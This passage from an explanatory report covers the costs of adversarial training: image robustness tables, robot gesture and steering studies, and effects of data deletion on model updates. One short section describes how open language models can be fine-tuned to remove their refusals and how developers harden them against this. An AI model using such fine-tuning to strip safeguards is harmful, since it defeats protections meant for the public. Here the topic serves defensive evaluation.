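| Training | Parameters trained | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet robust |
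|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 96.26% | 0.00% | 80.94% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, all parameters | 100% | 85.04% | 41.16% | 58.82% | 14.92% |
| Adversarial, low-rank adapter | 5.5% | 79.51% | 38.63% | 55.53% | 4.89% |
| Adversarial, selected parameters | 3.6% | 82.55% | 41.61% | 54.40% | 14.34% |

Updating 3.6 per cent of the parameters gave about as much robustness as updating all of them, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues describe the differences in robustness on two other networks as about 1 per cent, but under AutoAttack they were 2.1 and 2.7 points. Clean accuracy on those networks was 5.0 and 4.6 points lower.

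The savings are also modest. Peak memory fell from 6.6 to 5.6 gibibytes, but training still took about 4.8 hours because the program calculates every gradient before discarding most of them. The main benefit may be storage, since a firm with ten tasks could keep one shared network and a small set of changes for each task.

The selection of parameters also becomes out of date. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection after ten epochs, only about 56 per cent of the original parameters were chosen again. They haven't tested whether reselecting during training would help.

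### Language models hardened against harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open language model can fine-tune it, including to remove its refusals. A developer can try to prevent this by simulating harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusting the parameters so that such fine-tuning has little effect. This could also obstruct legitimate users, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning change the parameters by the same procedure. The risk is probably greatest when the legitimate task is close in subject to the harmful one, for instance if a laboratory wants to adapt a model hardened against biological misuse to vaccine research.

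The image experiments are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because the robust image models were trained to withstand altered inputs, not altered parameters, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* says that language models need their own study. A buyer could instead fine-tune the hardened model and its undefended counterpart on the same legitimate examples, tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each. The buyer should compare the number of steps as well as the final score, because a hardened model might reach the same accuracy but need ten times as many steps.

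### Natural changes to images

Adversarial training prepares a model for the small changes to a picture that would mislead it most, while fog or a cheap camera causes larger changes that aren't designed to mislead it. Wang and colleagues tested ViT-B on pictures with severe artificial blur, noise, weather effects and similar damage. The table compares the undefended model with a version whose parameters were all adversarially trained.

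| Collection | Clean, undefended | Clean, adversarial | Corrupted, undefended | Corrupted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 77.01% | 69.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 55.03% | 43.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 35.20% | 19.50% |

The undefended model remained more accurate than the adversarially trained one on corrupted images from all three datasets. Corruption narrowed its lead, from 22 to 11 points on CIFAR-100, mostly because it had more accuracy to lose. The adversarially trained model kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy on the CIFAR datasets (82 against 80 per cent on CIFAR-10) and a much smaller share on Tiny-ImageNet (33 against 43 per cent). Someone choosing a camera system for bad weather would therefore have no reason to prefer the adversarially trained model unless they also expected attacks.

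Robust models perform better than ordinary ones under some other changes in data. Salman and colleagues tested their ImageNet models on Stylized-ImageNet, which keeps the shapes of objects but changes their textures. The robust models beat the ordinary ones both before and after fine-tuning on it. Small attacks can disturb fine texture, so a model that has learned to rely less on texture should lose less accuracy when textures change.

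Artificial corruptions are an imperfect substitute for real conditions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work in which robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly related to robustness to natural shifts, at least for models trained from scratch. Later work found a closer relationship when the tests covered a wide range of corruptions. An organisation that knows where it will use a model should collect test images there.

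### Attacks that differ from those in training

A model trained at one perturbation budget is poorly protected against attacks with larger budgets. On Tiny-ImageNet, Hou and Liu's WideResNet trained at 1/255 classified only 3 per cent of images correctly under a 20-step attack of 8/255, compared with 40 per cent for one trained at 8/255. The simplest remedy is to vary the budget at random during training. Compared with training only at 8/255, this raised the clean accuracy of a smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 84.07 to 87.59 per cent, but lowered its accuracy under a 20-step attack of 8/255 from 43.10 to 39.21 per cent. Averaged over five attack strengths, including no attack, accuracy was 1.4 points higher with random budgets. They are a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know how strong attacks will be, but not for one who is mainly concerned about strong attacks.

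A different kind of attack can be a larger problem for a model than a stronger version of the attack it was trained against. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trained models against changes of at most 4/255 per channel, then tested them against attacks under other limits. One was an ℓ2 budget of 2, which lets an attacker switch four channels from black to full brightness (√4 = 2). Another was an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes and so allows the same switch in 75 channels. Training against small changes across the whole image does not expose a model to such large, concentrated ones.

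A developer could train against several kinds of attack together, but Hou and Liu point out that defences against different attacks tend to conflict. The developer would also have to guess which attacks to include.

### Robots that misread gestures and leave the road

In a robot, small losses of accuracy can add up to unsafe behaviour. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. An image classifier uses a camera to recognise the gestures that switch the robot on and off. A second network steers using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams.

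They fine-tuned the gesture classifier with no adversarial training and with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, then tested each version in seven situations, such as in direct sunlight or with the operator wearing a surgical mask. Clean accuracy was 98.4, 92.8 and 71.9 per cent respectively. The robot wrongly switched on or off twice with each of the first two versions and 18 times with the third. The 5.6-point loss of accuracy didn't increase the number of errors in this small test, but the larger loss made the robot unusable, even though most people couldn't see a change of 2/255.

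For the steering network, they replaced small changes to an input with a broader safety rule: never drive forward if something is within 20 centimetres in front. Training minimised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L\big(f_\theta(x),z_j\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on n recorded examples. The second term penalises the worst mistake in each set D of possible sensor readings with an obstacle in front, where z stands for the safe commands. The weight λ sets the importance of safety. The training program calculates an upper limit on the worst mistake, so it can guarantee that the finished network obeys the rule.

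| Strictness of the rule | Clean accuracy | Situations completed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84.7% | 7 |
| Level 1 (at least three neighbouring beams blocked) | 76.8% | 5 |
| Level 2 (one beam blocked) | 73.4% | 4 |
| Level 3 (one beam blocked, wider range of surroundings) | 53.2% | 0 |

The network without the rule completed every situation, but an attacker who altered its sensor readings could make it drive forward with a large object ten centimetres away. The level 1 and 2 networks were immune to this attack but failed in places such as a narrow hallway, where a safe path forward can look much like a blocked one. They failed only while driving forward, close to the limits of the rule. Seven situations are too few to measure the difference between levels 1 and 2, but the networks at stricter levels also failed in every situation where the level 1 network failed, so the pattern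 is probably real.

Small networks and basic training methods might have caused some of these failures. A follow-up a year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested larger networks and newer methods, 456 models in all.

One task was driving a simulated car along a road using camera images. The training images came from summer and winter. Each model then drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most models without adversarial training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No model trained with a large adversarial budget drove safely, even in those seasons. Adversarial training also made driving much worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn. Perhaps the edge of a leaf-covered road is the kind of faint pattern that adversarial training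 makes a model ignore.

The results for gestures are more encouraging. The table gives averages over five runs. Clean accuracy was measured on newly collected pictures, and robust accuracy on a separate set attacked at 8/255. ViT-Small has 22 million parameters and ViT-Large has 304 million.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
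| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 2/255 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8/255, with disturbed parameters | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last method also disturbs the model's parameters during training, which helps its robustness carry over to new pictures. The large network's clean accuracy was 3 points higher than its undefended counterpart's, although that is about the size of the variation between runs, and still 5.2 points below the best ordinary network's. Some smaller networks collapsed at 8/255 to about 41 per cent, the score for always predicting "idle".

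Lechner and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost to adversarial training is an order of magnitude larger than the improvements from newer methods. The driving results and most of the smaller networks fit that conclusion, but the large gesture network does not. That network's robustness may be overstated because the attack used to test it was simpler than AutoAttack. A small robot also might not have the computing power to run the network.

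### Keeping, deleting and replacing data

Organisations have to update models as customers, products and language change. Data protection law limits how long they can keep personal data and what else they can use it for, so an update may have to rely on recent records. The effect on performance depends on how quickly old records become less useful.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that records arrive at a steady rate and that a record's value for training halves every h years. An organisation that deletes records after T years keeps this share of the value it would have if it kept everything:

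$$s=1-2^{-T/h}$$

If error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.1, as in the earlier example of when to stop collecting ratings, deleting data multiplies the error by s^−0.1. The table gives the resulting increase.

| Time for a record's value to halve | Deletion after one year | Deletion after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Two years | 13% | 4.5% |
| Seven years | 27% | 15% |

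A shop predicting demand for fashionable clothes might be near the top row, and a hospital predicting the course of a slow disease near the bottom. The calculation assumes that old records are less useful but not misleading. Deleting misleading records, such as those of frauds that a bank has since made impossible, could improve the model.

When conditions recur, age is also a poor basis for deciding which records to delete. A firm that keeps three months of data will have no winter records when it trains a model in October. The simulated cars had trouble in autumn and at night because those conditions were missing from their training data. A short retention period could create a similar gap every year. Keeping a small sample from each season would avoid this with far fewer records than keeping everything.

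Some histories add little regardless of their age, such as most of the film ratings in Biega and colleagues' experiment and the browsing histories websites use to sell advertising space. But they withheld ratings at random, so their experiment doesn't show the effect of deleting the oldest ones. An organisation can test this on its own data by training one model on all its records and another on only the past year's, then comparing their predictions for the following month.

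Removing a record from storage in response to a deletion request doesn't remove its influence from a trained model. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record. This adds little computation for a firm that already retrains every month and can wait for the next run, but a lot for one that trains a large model once. Each retraining takes several times as much computation with adversarial training.

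Developers can reduce retraining by training 20 models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers, so that one deletion affects only one model. But 50 deletion requests spread at random would affect about 18 of the 20, so this advantage largely disappears when requests are common. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a particular drawback for robust training because it needs more examples.

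Differential privacy limits each record's influence in advance, but it can also make updating less effective. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, private fine-tuning on recent Wikipedia articles gave GPT-J little or none of the usual improvement on AI topics. For facts that change often, it may be better to leave the model unchanged and retrieve them from a database, where the organisation can correct or delete a record without retraining.
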